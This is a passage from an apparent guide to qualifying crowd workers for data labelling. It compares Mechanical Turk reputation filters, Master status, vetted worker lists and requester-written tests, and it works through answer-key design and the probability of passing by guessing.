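The survey also contained five attention checks. Nearly everyone could work out 17 − 12, perhaps because a sum stands out in a questionnaire about phones. In the two ordinary groups, only about 40% of workers also agreed that a runner would be tired after a marathon in extreme heat and that a student would be upset after failing an important exam. Fewer than 20% of workers in these groups got all five checks right, including one that asked whether a person diagnosed with cancer would feel glad, while at least 90% of the Masters did.

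The last check was strict, because it accepted only the lowest of seven levels of agreement. More importantly, the study set no minimum number of tasks, so the 95% group could have included new accounts whose rate meant nothing. The result is good evidence against using a 95% filter alone, but weaker evidence against combining it with a requirement for a long record.

Requiring a longer record did not always help much either. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) required workers to have 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% for a study of how patients decide to share data. Of 621 complete submissions, 414 failed at least two attention checks. The paper questions whether finding the good responses was worth the effort.

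Later papers cite very different failure rates from *Crowdsourcing quality concerns* (Dupuis, Renaud and Searle, 2022), which examined the same problem. Marshall and colleagues cite 27%, even with fairly strict entry requirements, while *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* cites over 85% for written answers. The two figures may refer to different filters or kinds of question, so neither helps much in choosing a threshold.

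In 2024 many researchers still used these filters or none. Shimoni and Axelrod found 110 psychology papers from that year that used Mechanical Turk. About two-thirds set no reputation requirement, nearly a quarter used the 95% threshold, and one required Master status.

### Elite workers and vetted lists

Masters did very well in the 2024 study, but Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*. They admitted only American Masters with an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and paid them more than $22 an hour. Even so, 126 of the 564 participants (22.3%) failed at least one of three checks.

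The headline figure exaggerates the problem. In the "honesty" check, workers rated how strongly they agreed that they had paid enough attention and made enough effort for the researchers to use their answers. Anyone who chose less than "strongly agree" failed, even if they agreed. Ninety-four people failed this check, 31 failed the logic check, which included the statement "I would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper", and 27 failed a check for finishing too quickly. The last two checks account for at most 58 people, so at least 68 of the 126 must have failed only the honesty check.

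If only the logic and time checks are counted, at most about 10% of the workers failed. That is close to what Shimoni and Axelrod found, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Masters were much more careful than other workers, but some were still careless.

Masters were probably also worth the money. Amazon's standard fee was 40% of the worker's pay for all but the smallest batches, and Shimoni and Axelrod put the extra charge for Masters at 5%. A $2 survey would cost $2.80 with ordinary workers and $2.90 with Masters. If fewer than 20% of ordinary workers pass all the checks and the requester pays everyone, each usable response costs more than $14. If 90% of Masters pass, each usable response costs about $3.22. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Research vigilance needed* (2022) quotes Saravanos as saying the surcharge is 20%, which would raise that figure only to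 about $3.56.

Requiring Master status limited the supply of workers. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited 161 Masters in total and did not know how many more there were. The Masters in their main experiment were also older, averaging 45 years compared with 33 for workers recruited without requirements. That age gap could affect judgements of whether a joke is offensive, though it may not matter for drawing boxes around cars. None of these studies measured labelling, but Morinaga and colleagues compared Master status directly with a qualification test on a labelling job. Their experiment belongs with the evidence on whether screening improves labels.

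CloudResearch's list was much larger. To test it, Hauser and colleagues invited 300 workers from the Approved Group, 300 from the Blocked Group and 300 from an open sample with at least 100 tasks and a 95% approval rate. They registered their plan in advance. The Approved Group did best on almost every measure:

| Measure | Approved | Open sample | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions right, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
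| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Named an implausible price for a soft drink | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers after being asked not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

One participant was willing to pay $780,000 for the drink.

Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, which sold access to the list of Approved workers. The test was also rather favourable to the list, because the company had sorted workers partly by attention and comprehension checks and then compared them on similar checks. The results show that the sorting was stable, which is useful, but not that Approved workers would be good at an unfamiliar labelling task.

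Hauser and colleagues also recruited a fourth group of workers, with at least 1,000 tasks and a 99% approval rate, which would have shown whether a strict free filter could match CloudResearch's list. They did not interpret the results, because the company had already sorted over 95% of the group into Approved or Blocked, and because fewer than 3,500 workers on the whole platform met the requirements. Such a small pool is a drawback of strict filters, since a requester who needs many workers, or new ones for each study, would soon run out.

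### What a high task count does to newcomers

Requiring thousands of approved tasks puts a heavy burden on new workers, who must do badly paid work to reach the threshold. Kummerfeld (2021) calls this work "qualification labour" in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*. The requirement seems harmless to a requester, who only has to choose a number from a menu.

Kummerfeld first looked at what thresholds requesters used. Papers rarely reported them, so he collected advice from courses, blogs and worker forums. Amazon's blog had mentioned the setting in four posts, using 5,000 tasks as the example three times and 10,000 once. A forum guide told new workers to focus on approval milestones rather than earnings for their first 1,000 tasks. This advice undermines the filter, since a worker who follows it will pick the quickest tasks, and a high count is then weak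 evidence of skill.

Kummerfeld used workers' reports on Reddit to estimate how long it took them to get 5,000 approvals. The reports ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, the median is almost 200 hours, or about 140 seconds per task. The abstract describes it as 2.25 months of full-time effort, which would be roughly twice as many hours, so the lower figure is safer. Workers who post about their milestones on Reddit may also not be typical.

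Kummerfeld cites a median wage on the platform of $2.54 an hour, so a worker would have earned about $500 in 200 hours, compared with $1,450 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Tasks that required a minimum number of approvals paid a median of $4.14 an hour, but newcomers could not get them.

He then tested whether the high thresholds were necessary. He divided American workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, and gave each group two language tasks. About 15 workers from each group did each task.

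The harder task was a form of coreference resolution, which means finding all the words in a text that refer to the same thing. Workers read a 244-word document and marked every mention of two particular people or things. Kummerfeld scored them with an F-score, which combines the share of their marks that were right with the share of the true mentions they found. He counted 80% or more as a good effort. The easier task was to rate how positive or negative ten pieces of text were. A worker did well if their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from those in an existing dataset by less than 0.15 on average.

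On the coreference task, fewer than 25% of workers did well in the groups with approval rates below 99%. Among those at 99% or above, workers with more approved tasks did better. The approval rate also mattered on the sentiment task, but at 99% or above, the groups with the fewest and the most approved tasks did better than those in the middle.

Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 tasks without much loss of quality, and perhaps further for some jobs. The evidence for any exact number is weak because each group had only 15 workers. One person changes a group's result by nearly seven percentage points, and a true success rate of 65% could easily be measured anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The finding about approval rates is firmer because it appeared in both tasks and across many groups. In a larger follow-up with at least 1,000 tasks and a 99% approval rate,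 60 of 92 workers (65%) did well on coreference.

On the coreference task, 657 people opened the job and returned it without submitting, three times as many as the 216 who finished. More people returned it in the groups that scored well. Experienced workers may have been better at recognising a job they would do badly or that would take too long. If so, part of the benefit of experience came from people leaving, and a requester who makes the job hard to leave would lose that part.

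A 99% threshold is also unfair to new workers, because someone with 100 tasks can have only one rejection and still qualify. Kummerfeld warns that relying on approval rates makes workers more vulnerable to requesters who reject good work. He recommends using no task-count filter, or running a trial to find the lowest one that works. He prefers to run a short preliminary task with few entry requirements, then admit only the people who did well to the main task.

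Roundtable's *Measuring Data Quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2024) compared minimums of zero, 5,000 and 10,000 tasks by asking workers what came to mind about Boston. The 10,000-task group gave the largest share of good human answers, but all three groups gave many junk answers and many that appeared to come from a language model. This is weak evidence because Roundtable sells the software that classified the answers and its post gives no sample sizes. The post also raises a sensible worry that experienced workers may be better at fitting AI into their routine.

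### How the options compare

Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that researchers, not the platform, are responsible for data quality. They describe Mechanical Turk as a tool that required expertise and did not suit every study. Their argument is a bit harsh on researchers who followed the standard advice and set a 95% filter, but it is right about labelling, because a platform's filters can't measure whether a worker understands a requester's definition of "abusive".

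The table compares the options as they stood on Mechanical Turk.

| | Approval rate and task count | Master status | Vetted list | Requester's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost no preparation | A surcharge on each task | Depends on the vendor | Writing, marking and paying for the test |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate if enough Masters were available | Immediate | A recruitment stage before the main task |
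| Pool | Large at 95%, under 3,500 people at 99% and 1,000 tasks | Unknown, probably small | About 100,000 in 2022 | Everyone who takes the test and passes |
| Fit to the task | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, mostly survey skills | Direct, if the questions resemble the work |
| Bought or rented accounts | Weak, because the record came with the account | Weak for the same reason, though Amazon kept monitoring | Somewhat better, because the vendor also checked devices and locations | Better, because the user must pass the test or find an account that has |
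| Newcomers | Shut out by high task counts | Shut out until Amazon promoted them | Admitted once vetted | Admitted if they can do the work |

The study of puppet accounts found people advertising accounts for sale that had thousands of approved tasks. A buyer could get past any filter based on the account's record. A test at least makes the buyer do the work once, although the buyer could then hand the account to somebody else.

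Whether it is worth preparing your own test depends on the size of the main task. If the test takes a day to prepare and the main task consists of 300 easy labels, it would be simpler to buy the labels from workers who pass the platform's filters and read through the results. For 100,000 labels, a day of preparation is a small part of the budget, and one bad worker can do far more damage.

### A hosted test or a separate screening job

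On Mechanical Turk, a requester could screen workers with the platform's own test feature or with an ordinary task. Workers called a task used this way a "qualification HIT". HIT stands for "human intelligence task", the platform's name for a task.

The hosted test was quick for everyone once it was running. According to TurkerView, its main settings were a timer, which limited how long a worker had, and a "retake delay", which set how soon someone who failed could try again. Workers had only one attempt if the requester left the delay out, but could try again immediately if it was set to zero. A delay of zero is dangerous with a short multiple-choice test, because someone with a one in 18 chance of passing by luck has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 13 attempts.

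Text boxes made automatic marking of a hosted test harder to set up. The test also had to fit Amazon's template, so it was better suited to checking whether workers knew the rules than whether they could apply them with the real labelling software.

A screening job avoided that problem because it could use the same interface, instructions and kind of material as the main task. Before admitting anyone, the requester could read written answers, see how long people took and notice if several accounts gave the same odd reply. But someone had to mark the work and assign the qualifications, and some applicants would have found other work while they waited.

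The two methods also treated workers differently. Requesters could choose to pay for a screening job as they would for any other task, but TurkerView notes that such jobs were often unpaid or badly paid.

Some requesters instead put the screening questions at the start of the main task and turned away anyone who got them wrong, which requires no custom qualification. Kummerfeld objects that the people who fail go unpaid for their work. He gives an example that required at least 70% on three questions, so even a good worker would be turned away for one mistake.

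For most labelling, a separate screening job is better because it tests the actual work and lets the requester look for suspicious patterns. A hosted test suits a task with clear multiple-choice answers and a steady flow of new applicants, especially when marking by hand would cause long delays.

A requester could also keep updating the score behind a custom qualification. TurkerView describes one requester, ProductRNR, whose system gave workers a score and adjusted it as they completed more tasks. Workers who fell below a minimum lost access. This combines the qualification test with later checks and gives people who pass a reason to keep working carefully.

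### Choosing on the platforms that remain

A requester on Prolific or CloudResearch's Connect shouldn't simply copy the thresholds from Mechanical Turk. A 99% approval rate means something different on a platform where requesters reject more work, or where the company removes bad workers before their ratings fall.

The evidence about the Approved Group may not apply to Connect either, because Hauser and colleagues studied workers on Mechanical Turk. Kay's finding that almost nobody on Connect or Prolific contradicted themselves is more relevant, though it concerns survey answers rather than labels.

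Before committing to either platform, a requester should check in its current documentation whether a paid job can be reserved for a chosen list of people. If it can't, the platform has no equivalent of a custom qualification, and the requester has to put the test inside the main task. The requester also needs to know how the platform calculates its ratings, what rating a new account starts with, and whether someone who fails a screening job must still receive full pay.

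### A loose filter followed by a test

A large labelling job usually works best with a loose filter and a test of the actual task. The filter should check what a test measures poorly, such as the worker's country, and exclude accounts with clearly bad records, but it shouldn't require thousands of earlier tasks. The requester then gives a short paid screening job to more people than the main task needs and admits those who do well, whatever their record.

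Kummerfeld's coreference task, which paid 60 cents, gives a rough idea of what loosening the filter costs. Suppose a requester uses it as a screening job and needs 40 good workers. Among workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, about 65% did well, so the requester would have to test about 62 people, for $37 before fees. If a looser filter lowered that share to 25%, the requester would have to test 160, for $96. The extra $59 is little for a large project, and the looser filter gives newcomers a chance to show that they can do the work.

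However, loosening the filter is riskier when people can pass by guessing. About 5.5% of people who answer by coin flip would pass the cattle-photograph test described earlier. Suppose all capable applicants pass and the rest flip coins. If 65% of applicants are capable, about 3% of those admitted will be coin-flippers. If only 25% are capable, the figure rises to about 14%, because more applicants are guessing.

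The platform filter can be very loose when the test is hard to pass by luck, as it is when workers have to mark words in a document. With a short multiple-choice test, the requester should make the test longer or keep a somewhat stricter filter. To decide how strict, the requester can run a small trial that opens the screening job to workers with both long and short records, and compare how many in each group do well. The requester should raise the minimum record length only if hardly anyone with a short record passes.

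## Writing the test questions

A good test question has one answer that almost everyone who understands the task would give, and a wrong answer that would tempt someone who doesn't. The best source of questions is usually the data that needs labelling. Most of the work is choosing the items and making sure the requester's own answers are right.

### Building an answer key

The requester has to write the instructions before experts answer the test questions, because experts who read a vague instruction differently will produce an inconsistent answer key. *Thomson* (2026), which describes how to get reliable labels from specialists such as doctors and lawyers, recommends checking the draft instructions against a list of likely gaps before any expert starts labeling. Otherwise the requester learns about the gaps only when the experts disagree, after paying for expensive labels.

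The requester then draws a sample of real items, several times larger than the test, and asks several people who know the task to label it without seeing each other's answers. If they talk first, some of them will agree only because they defer to whoever sounds most confident. Afterwards they can discuss why their labels differed. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, and sometimes the instructions need another sentence. If the item is simply hard to label, it shouldn't be in the test.

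Two experts are rarely enough to check that an item has a clear answer. If each expert is equally likely to choose either of two answers, two experts will still agree half the time, while four will all agree only one time in eight.

The instruction-backtranslation project admitted 29 of 1,000 applicants to a task in which workers chose the better of two answers written by a language model. To build the test, the researchers took 200 questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange and had a model write two answers to each. Four researchers then chose the answer they preferred or marked "neither". They picked ten pairs on which all four had preferred the same answer. They left out pairs that were too easy, such as those where one answer contained random words, so that applicants would have to read both answers carefully.

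A few disputed questions in a short test can make many more competent workers fail. If the pass mark is eight out of ten and competent workers have a 95% chance of matching the key on each question, about 1% of them will fail. If three of the questions are disputed, and competent workers match the key on those only 70% of the time, about 10% will fail.

Unanimity among workers is a fairly good sign that an item has one defensible answer. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those the workers had labelled unanimously. Pairs of workers agreed only 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics, but over 90% of the time on clear-cut ones.

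A model can help find clear items in a large dataset. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They ranked pairs of answers by how far the predicted probability was from 50% and used the top-ranked pairs as gold questions. In most of the six datasets, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the top-ranked tenth of pairs. That could still leave a few bad questions in every hundred, and they suggest that experts check the selection. The method also favours obvious items, which are presumably the easiest for a worker's chatbot too.

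### Covering the rules

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* recommends that a test made of gold questions cover the different kinds of question in the task. It helps to list the instructions' rules and write at least one question for each.

For *PaCo* (2021), a dataset about the conditions under which everyday statements hold, workers read 366 words of instructions and then answered ten questions. Each question tested a single rule and offered two responses that somebody might write in the real task. For example, the instructions discouraged negative sentences, so in two of the questions the wrong response contained a negative verb.

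If workers will be labeling abusive comments, and the instructions say that reporting someone else's insult isn't abuse, the test could include "My landlord called me a worthless idiot when I asked about the heating." A worker who knows the rule will mark this as acceptable, while one who is only looking for rude words will mark it as abusive.

Test questions chosen at random from the data won't cover the rules well. If 10% of comments are abusive, a random set of ten will contain one abusive comment on average, and a worker who answers "not abusive" every time will score about 90%. The test of cattle photographs avoided this by using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" images. The requester should include enough examples of each label, even if the test no longer matches the proportions in the data.

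The questions should vary in difficulty. Someone who misses easy questions probably isn't reading, while someone who gets those right and misses the harder ones may have misunderstood a rule. If every question is hard, both people get a low score and the requester can't tell them apart.

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had workers answer a question, read an explanation generated by a language model, and answer again. They wrote medium and hard test questions by hand. Each tested part of the instructions, such as reading the explanation correctly or connecting it to the question. They report that the test removed many workers who did not understand the task or were cheating. They also removed people who finished a task in under five seconds.

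Writing more questions than one test needs is worthwhile, because gold questions are easier to recognise in a small pool, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns. In *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq*, Ning, Wu and colleagues describe free software that gives each applicant a random selection of questions, such as ten out of 20. If the test is organised by rule, it would be better to draw questions for each rule separately, since a simple random draw could leave out a rule.

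### Trying the questions out

People whose work the requester already trusts should take the test before any applicant sees it. They can be colleagues who had no part in writing the questions, or workers who did well on an earlier job. If three out of five miss the same question, the most likely explanation is a bad question. Joshi and colleagues tested their task within their own team, then on Mechanical Turk's practice site, and then in small batches with real workers. They asked for comments along the way and changed the task in response.

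Some faults will show up only when more people have taken the test. The Crowdaq software shows requesters which questions applicants often get wrong. A high error rate can mean that the answer key is wrong or that the question is difficult but fair. People who do well on the rest of the test should get a fair question right more often than people who do badly. If they don't, the requester should check the key and the wording.

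### What each kind of question catches

Plain gold questions should make up most of the test, but other kinds of question can catch problems that they miss.

| Kind of question | Example | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gold question | A comment that all the experts labelled the same way | People who don't know the rules or don't apply them | People who try hard only during the test |
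| Instruction check | "Please select the first option" | People and simple programs that don't read the text | People who read it but misunderstand the task |
| Deliberately ambiguous question | A question with two equally good answers and a way to report the problem | People who choose an answer even when none is clearly best | People who report every question, unless clear questions are included too |
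| Free-text reason | "Why did you prefer this answer?" | Lucky guesses, and right answers that rest on a misunderstanding | Reasons that come from a language model |
| Repeated item | The same pair of texts shown twice, some time apart | People whose answers vary at random | People who make the same mistake both times |

An instruction check can ask about a rule, as the *PaCo* questions did, or tell the worker what to click. A direct instruction is easy to write and leaves no doubt about the right answer, but it looks unlike the rest of the task. Liu and colleagues compared such instructions with ordinary gold questions by having 90 people on Prolific choose between pairs of answers. For each kind of check, they compared how accurate people who got every check right and people who missed at least one were on the other pairs.

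The gap in accuracy was larger with the ordinary gold questions, so those questions were better at identifying good workers. The paper also concludes from this that they influence workers' behaviour more strongly. That is harder to accept, because a question can identify careful workers without making anyone more careful.

Written reasons take much longer to check than multiple-choice answers. The instruction-backtranslation researchers rejected applicants whose explanations were nonsensical or incoherent. With ten reasons from each applicant, they could have had 10,000 to read. A requester can save most of that time by scoring the multiple-choice answers first and reading the reasons only from people who would otherwise pass.

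Repeated items work best in the main task, because someone who sees the same item twice in a ten-question test will probably remember it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compared summaries written by people and by language models, repeated 5% of its items during the main task to measure how consistent each worker was. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a program that always chooses the first option is perfectly consistent if the options stay in the same order.

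### The QuALITY test

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, to test how well language models understand long documents. They hired freelance writers to write the questions and Mechanical Turk workers to check them. In one of the checking jobs, workers read a whole text, answered 20 questions about it, and said whether each question had a single best answer. The researchers discarded questions that most of the workers considered ambiguous or unanswerable.

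The job needed people who could read well and would admit it when a question made no sense. The qualification test was a smaller version of the job. Applicants read a passage of about 3,000 words, answered ten multiple-choice questions and judged the quality of each question. Two of the ten were deliberately ambiguous. The researchers later found a third that was ambiguous by accident and excluded it from the scoring.

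To pass, a worker had to:

- answer at least six of the seven remaining clear questions correctly (the paper also gives this as seven out of eight, presumably counting the flawed question)
- identify at least one of the two deliberately ambiguous questions as ambiguous or unanswerable
- recognise at least half of the clear questions as clear

Under these conditions, a worker who calls every question ambiguous fails for rejecting the clear ones, and a worker who calls every question clear fails for missing both ambiguous ones. Knowing the material isn't enough to pass, and someone guessing at random would hardly ever get six of the seven clear questions right.

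The test was less suitable for the workers' second job, which gave them only 45 seconds to search a text for an answer, because it didn't measure how well they could skim. The researchers instead added an easy catch question to each set of ten, such as one asking who said a particular line, which a worker could find by searching the page. Workers got 83.8% of these right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

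Of the 148 people who completed the qualification test, 45 (30.4%) passed. Those who failed were not necessarily bots or cheats, because honest workers can fail a test like this in many ways. Everyone who failed had also met an entry filter of more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, though that filter is far from perfect.

Suppose a conscientious worker gets each clear question right 85% of the time and spots each ambiguous one 60% of the time. If the answers are independent, the worker has a 72% chance of getting at least six of the seven clear questions right and an 84% chance of spotting at least one ambiguous question. About 40% of such workers would fail one or both of these requirements, even before the rule about recognising clear questions is applied.

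The same project used a trial to choose its writers. In the first round of hiring, 26 people each wrote ten questions for a new passage, three of the researchers assessed their work, and the project hired the best 15. Being rejected doesn't suggest that the other 11 acted in bad faith, and the same is true of the workers who failed the reading test.

The failure rate also depends on how many workers the requester wants. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) describes a project in which workers wrote reading-comprehension questions and experts graded at least four questions from each worker. According to the paper, the pass rate was partly a result of wanting a large pool of writers to keep a few people from dominating the dataset. A project that needs only a small team can turn away many people who would have done a decent job.

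### Tests that also teach

A worker can fail because nobody has explained the task properly, so some requesters give feedback during the test. But feedback on each question also reveals the answer key.

The Crowdaq software keeps teaching and testing separate. Workers start with a tutorial that explains the right answers, such as labeling only "294" as the quantity in "294 deaths". A sensible person could easily get this wrong without being told the project's rule. The exam that follows reports how many mistakes a worker made and whether they passed, but not which answers were wrong. Ning and colleagues advise requesters to improve the instructions and tutorial rather than use the exam to teach.

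In *Intentonomy*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2020) combined the two. They wanted to label photographs by why someone might post them on social media, such as to show love or appreciate nature. Workers saw a photograph beside four others and selected those that clearly expressed a different intention. The task is odd because someone might post a beach photograph for the same reason as a mountain photograph, but for a different reason from another beach photograph.

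Their test had four questions. One asked whether the applicant had an Instagram account, which was a requirement, and the other three each showed a photograph with two possible substitutes. The researchers chose the images so that a substitute could have similar content but a different intention, or different content but a similar intention. These questions introduced workers to the distinction and checked whether they understood it. The test was a weak filter, since someone guessing would get all three image questions right one time in eight. The researchers also relied on later checks. Each task contained a catch question, workers received messages about how many they had failed, and only the best workers could continue after the first 100 tasks.

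Feedback is much safer when the answer is too detailed to guess. Spiro, Huston and Bregler (2012), in *Markerless Motion Capture in the Crowd*, paid workers to track parts of the body in videos, such as a baseball pitcher's hands and knees. At first they had no test and checked every submission themselves. Many workers marked a single frame and submitted it, while others clicked at random. Collecting several versions and taking the median position cost more, and the researchers still had to check most of the work by hand.

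The researchers then introduced a test in which workers tracked three points over 90 frames of a baseball pitch, which gave 270 positions. The software filled in the movement between the frames workers marked, so they didn't have to click 270 times. A program added up the distances between each worker's positions and an expert's, and converted the total into a percentage. Workers could check their score at any time but could submit only once they had reached 80%, which the researchers considered satisfactory but not perfect. The researchers also recorded the final scores so that they could reserve some jobs for the best workers.

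Showing workers their score did little harm here because they could only improve it by tracking the pitcher more accurately, which was the skill the researchers wanted. On a test of ten yes-or-no questions, however, a worker could find all the right answers by changing one at a time and watching the score.

A total score can hide a specific misunderstanding. The full task for baseball pitches asked workers to track 13 points, including one on the bridge of the nose. When the researchers compared workers' tracking with motion-capture recordings, they found that most workers had marked the centre of the head instead. A test that covers three points can't check the rules for all 13, and a worker who places one point slightly wrong in every frame could still score well overall.

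### Care or agreement

A qualification test can check whether workers are careful, using questions that any attentive person with the necessary skills can answer, or whether they make the same judgements as the requester. The two kinds of test can look identical to workers, but they select different people.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) describes a test of whether workers read carefully. Workers had to get four out of five reading questions right, and most of the questions came from real exams. Those who passed took a separate writing test, since someone who reads carefully may still write bad questions. Using published exam questions saves time, but applicants may be able to find the answers online.

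Some tasks also require background knowledge that even careful workers may not have. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), people who wanted to judge videos about a scientific paper first had to answer seven of ten background questions correctly. The instructions told them not to use search engines or language models. But a language model had written the answer key, so anyone who ignored the instructions would probably have done well.

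The instruction-backtranslation screen measured agreement, with a threshold of 85%. Choosing "neither" counted as half a match, so an applicant could give at most one wrong answer or two "neither" answers in ten questions.

Requiring exact agreement is often too strict for ratings on a scale. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* had candidates on Prolific rate the summaries of 20 texts from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Candidates passed if their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with an expert's on all four criteria, and 167 of 787 (21%) passed. A correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together, so someone who rated every summary one point lower than the expert would still get a perfect 1. That is reasonable if the requester mainly wants to know which summaries are better, but it would be a problem if a score of 3 had to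 mean the same thing for everyone.

A bigger weakness is that a single expert supplied the answer key for each subject, so a candidate who failed might have agreed with a different expert. The expert on European Union law could also use translation tools, while candidates for that subject needed native-level ability in the language. Some candidates may therefore have understood the texts better than the expert did.

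The agreement test in *RiskCueBench* (2026), a dataset of videos that show early signs of danger, was even stricter. Workers labelled 50 videos and had to match the experts on more than 98% of the category labels. If each video had one such label, a worker who disagreed once would fail. Workers also needed more than 90% agreement on when the signs appeared and how to describe them. Seven people passed. That standard might be defensible for nearly factual labels, but for more subjective ones it would mostly select people who think like the experts.

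OpenAI's hiring for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of screening for agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains how the company chose about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Some of the material was toxic, sexual or political, so OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

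OpenAI's screening had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 on the 1-to-7 scale they used to rate the written replies. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

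The 75% agreement limit was close to the rate at which researchers had agreed with each other in earlier work on ranking summaries, about 73%. A much higher limit would have required candidates to agree with the researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. So choosing people who agree with the researchers won't necessarily produce a group whose members agree more with each other. The lower agreement doesn't show that screening made the labels worse, because people can agree on a bad answer, and people who notice subtle problems may have more to disagree about.

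The choice between the two kinds of test depends on whose judgement the labels are meant to represent. A company that wants to apply its own definition of abuse to 100,000 comments should test for agreement, because a worker with a different definition will produce wrong labels however careful they are. A researcher who wants to know which comments the public finds offensive should test for care. If the researcher admits only people who share the researcher's view, the labels will mostly repeat that view. The test should use questions that don't depend on opinion, such as what a comment is about or whom it addresses.

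## Setting the pass mark

A pass mark should keep out people who are guessing and let in people who can do the work. No short test does both perfectly, but the requester can estimate both error rates before anyone takes the test.

### The chance of passing by luck

Suppose a test has n questions and a worker needs at least k right answers to pass. Let p be the worker's chance of getting any one question right. The chance of passing is

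P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from k to n.

Here i is a number of right answers high enough to pass, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n questions. pⁱ is the chance of getting those i questions right, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the chance of getting all the others wrong.

On a test of ten yes/no questions with a pass mark of eight, like the one for cattle photographs, someone who flips a coin passes 5.47% of the time. Each answer is right with probability p = 0.5, so all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 45 have eight right answers, ten have nine and one has ten, for a total of 56 passing patterns. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes 92.98% of the time.

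The false admission rate is the share of guessers who pass, here 5.47%. The false rejection rate is the share of good workers who fail, here 7.02%.

| Pass mark out of ten | Guesser, two options | Guesser, four options | Worker who is right 90% of the time | Worker who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.2% | 0.35% | 98.7% | 87.9% |
| 8 | 5.47% | 0.04% | 93.0% | 67.8% |
| 9 | 1.07% | 0.003% | 73.6% | 37.6% |
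| 10 | 0.10% | 0.0001% | 34.9% | 10.7% |

Raising the yes/no mark to nine keeps out most of the lucky guessers, but it also fails more than a quarter of the workers who are right 90% of the time. Giving each question four options works better because the requester can then lower the mark to seven, which admits nearly all the good workers and only about one guesser in 285.

This works only if the wrong options are plausible. A worker who can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two has a 50% chance on each question, and would reach a pass mark of seven 17.2% of the time.

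Morinaga and colleagues also wrote a second, harder cattle test, with seven images, five possible labels and a pass mark of five. A guesser would pass it only 0.47% of the time, even though it has three fewer questions than their yes/no test. A worker who labels 90% of images correctly would pass 97.4% of the time. But on harder images, a capable worker might label only 80% correctly, and would then fail about one time in seven.

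The formula assumes that p is the same for every question and that the answers are independent (getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right). These assumptions are safe for a worker who flips a coin but less so for an honest worker. If three of the ten questions depend on the same rule, a careful worker who misreads that rule will score at most seven and fail.

The 90% figure is also an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. The requester can roughly estimate the true figure by giving the questions to people whose work it already trusts.

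### Marks that real projects have chosen

*CounterCount* (2026) compared how people and AI models count things in pictures. Candidates saw images such as a cat with three legs and chose from four possible counts. To pass, they had to answer at least eight questions with at least 87.5% accuracy, which allows one mistake in eight. The paper explains that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators. That is the rate expected for workers who are right about 97% of the time. For workers who are right 90% of the time, it would be 57%.

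Other projects are stricter. For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), people who would write grading criteria watched a training video and took a ten-item quiz with a pass mark of 90%. Each item paired a true/false question with a related multiple-choice question. If both answers must be right and the multiple-choice question has four options, a random guesser has a one-in-eight chance of getting an item right. Even a pass mark of 60% would then let through only about one guesser in 2,000.

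The higher mark therefore screens out few additional guessers. It mostly selects people who have learned the guidelines well, which may be worth doing, but it also fails many workers who are usually right. Someone who is right 90% of the time on each part of a question gets both parts right 81% of the time and would reach nine out of ten on only 41% of attempts.

The same project required its question writers to score 95% on another set of gold tasks. A percentage like this means little without the number of questions, because a 95% pass mark allows no mistakes on any test with fewer than 20 questions.

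### How many of those admitted are guessers

The false admission rate is the share of guessers who get in, but the requester usually cares more about the share of admitted workers who are guessers. That also depends on who applies. Bayes' rule gives

share of guessers among those admitted = b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × g),

where b is the share of guessers among the candidates, a is a guesser's chance of passing and g is a good worker's chance of passing.

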